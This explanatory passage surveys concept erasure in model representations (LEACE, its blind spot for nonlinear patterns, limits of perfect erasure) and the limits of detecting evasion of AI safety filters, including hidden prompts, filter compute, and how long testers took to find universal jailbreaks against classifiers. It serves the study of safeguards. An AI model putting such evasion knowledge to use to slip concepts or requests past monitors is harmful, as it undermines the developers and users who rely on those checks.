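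If two classes have the same mean representation, no linear predictor can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess. This is because replacing every representation with its class mean cannot increase the predictor's average loss, and when the means are equal, the predictor then gives the same answer for every input. Belrose and colleagues also proved the converse, that if no linear predictor beats a constant guess, the class means must be equal.

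LEACE makes the means equal by changing each representation *x* to

*r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*⁺*PW*(*x* − μ).

Here μ is the overall mean, *W* rescales the data to vary equally in every direction, *P* picks out the directions correlated with the concept, and *W*⁺ reverses the rescaling. No edit of this linear kind achieves the guarantee with a smaller average squared change. When Belrose and colleagues erased gender from representations of short biographies, linear classifiers could identify gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

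Four points are enough to show what the guarantee leaves out.

| Point | Class | Product of the coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | Sled | 1 |
| (−1, −1) | Sled | 1 |
| (1, −1) | Other | −1 |
| (−1, 1) | Other | −1 |

Both classes have a mean of (0, 0). If "sled" counts as 1 and "other" as 0, a linear predictor *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ has an average squared error of

1/4 + (*b* − 1/2)² + *w*₁² + *w*₂².

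The error is smallest when both weights are zero and *b* is 1/2, so the best predictor guesses 1/2 for every point. LEACE therefore leaves the four points unchanged, even though the product of the two coordinates identifies the class every time.

The guarantee does not cover every use of a linear score. For example, a hand-set rule that labels a point "sled" when its coordinates add up to more than 1 gets three of the four points right. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that equal means do not guarantee an AUROC of 0.5 either. If a linear score gives four sled texts 3, −1, −1 and −1 and every other text 0, both averages are 0. But the sled text scores higher in only a quarter of the pairs, so the AUROC is 0.25. Reversing the score raises it to 0.75.

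Steering a model's activations away from a concept has the same limit. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that this kind of steering is a special case of LEACE when the activations are standardised.

How much the limit matters depends on how models store and use concepts. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove linear information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from every layer of several language models. For a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the error in predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions made no difference, so the model evidently relied on the linear information. However, neural networks also compute nonlinearly, and Belrose and colleagues suggest that a model trained under such a constraint might learn to encode the concept nonlinearly. The guarantee also applies only to data like that used to calculate the means, and that data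 may not include coded requests.

### Erasing what nonlinear predictors can find

Removing a concept completely limits what else can remain. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives the bound

*I*(*Z*; *X*) ≤ *H*(*X* | *A*),

where *X* is the original representation, *Z* the edited one and *A* the concept. The left side is the information that *Z* keeps about *X*. The right side is the uncertainty about *X* that remains for someone who knows *A*.

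If the four points are equally likely, each carries two bits of information, one of which is the class, so erasing the class leaves at most one bit. Keeping only the first coordinate preserves that bit without revealing the class, because the coordinate is equally likely to be 1 or −1 in either class. The edit then has to discard the second coordinate, even though that coordinate alone also reveals nothing about the class. The proof assumes a finite set of representations, with none shared between classes, and the practical method requires the probability of each one.

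Recent methods try to approach this ideal with real data. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, found that nonlinear classifiers could still partly recover concepts that earlier nonlinear methods had tried to erase. Their method removes a concept gradually and measures how much useful information is lost along the way. It preserved more of that information in more capable language models, whose representations separate different kinds of information better.

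*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, October 2026) gives conditions for complete erasure. The method trains an encoder to produce the edited representation and a decoder to rebuild the original from the edited representation and the concept's label. If the edited representation is statistically independent of the concept and the decoder rebuilds the original perfectly, no predictor of any kind can recover the concept, and no other edit that achieves this independence could keep more information. In the four-point example, the encoder keeps the first coordinate, and the decoder multiplies it by 1 for "sled" or −1 for "other" to recover the second.

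Training on a limited number of examples may not meet these conditions. The theorem also assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of the concept, which is rarely true of a subject like a sled. Snow and runners both make a sled more likely, so erasing every clue to the sled would also erase some information about snow and runners. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) similarly warns that a later model may infer an erased concept from information that the edit preserved.

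Belrose and colleagues conjecture that hiding a concept from every nonlinear predictor without damaging other information is infeasible unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a representation could contain the concept in encrypted form. This resembles the obstacle in Ball's theorem, where the information is present but takes too much computation to uncover. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes the general problem as largely open, and Simai and colleagues' conditional guarantee does not fully solve it.

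These studies mostly remove attributes such as gender from stored representations of text, which is different from removing an image generator's ability to draw something.

### Making evasion expensive

A common reply to impossibility theorems is that security measures only need to make an attack take more effort than it is worth. Glukhov and colleagues accept that better detection can make evasion harder, and they recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, with access controls that limit what untrusted users and inputs can reach. A proof that some evasion exists does not show how long it would take to find or whether the answer would be useful.

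The theorem by Ball and colleagues gives the attacker a computational advantage, because writing the hidden prompt takes about as much computation as writing an ordinary one, while detecting it takes nearly as much as running the model. This result applies only to the specially constructed model. Exploiting the limit of linear erasure also takes little computation when the hidden pattern is simple, since the four-point example needs only one multiplication. Rice's theorem and the argument about reversible codes give no estimate of the computation needed.

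In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) tested how the rate of harmful outputs changed as filters used more computation. The rate fell at first and then levelled off above zero. This is weak evidence of a lasting limit, because they identified harmful outputs by keywords and some of their filters also relied on keywords. Better filters or more careful labelling might have lowered the rate further.

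Dutt and colleagues also argue that ordinary safety training makes harmful outputs less likely but not impossible. That may be good enough for a company that wants to make attacks take more effort. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, an attacker needs 10,000 attempts on average, and the company could suspend the account long before then. Once the company has published the model's weights, it can't stop an attacker this way.

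Tests with skilled people measure more directly how hard evasion is. Anthropic's testers took nearly four times as long to find a universal jailbreak when one classifier judged requests and answers together instead of separately. By contrast, retraining can restore an erased concept to a downloaded image generator in minutes. The time spent finding a jailbreak overstates the effort later users need if the finder publishes it, because they can copy the method until the developer blocks it.
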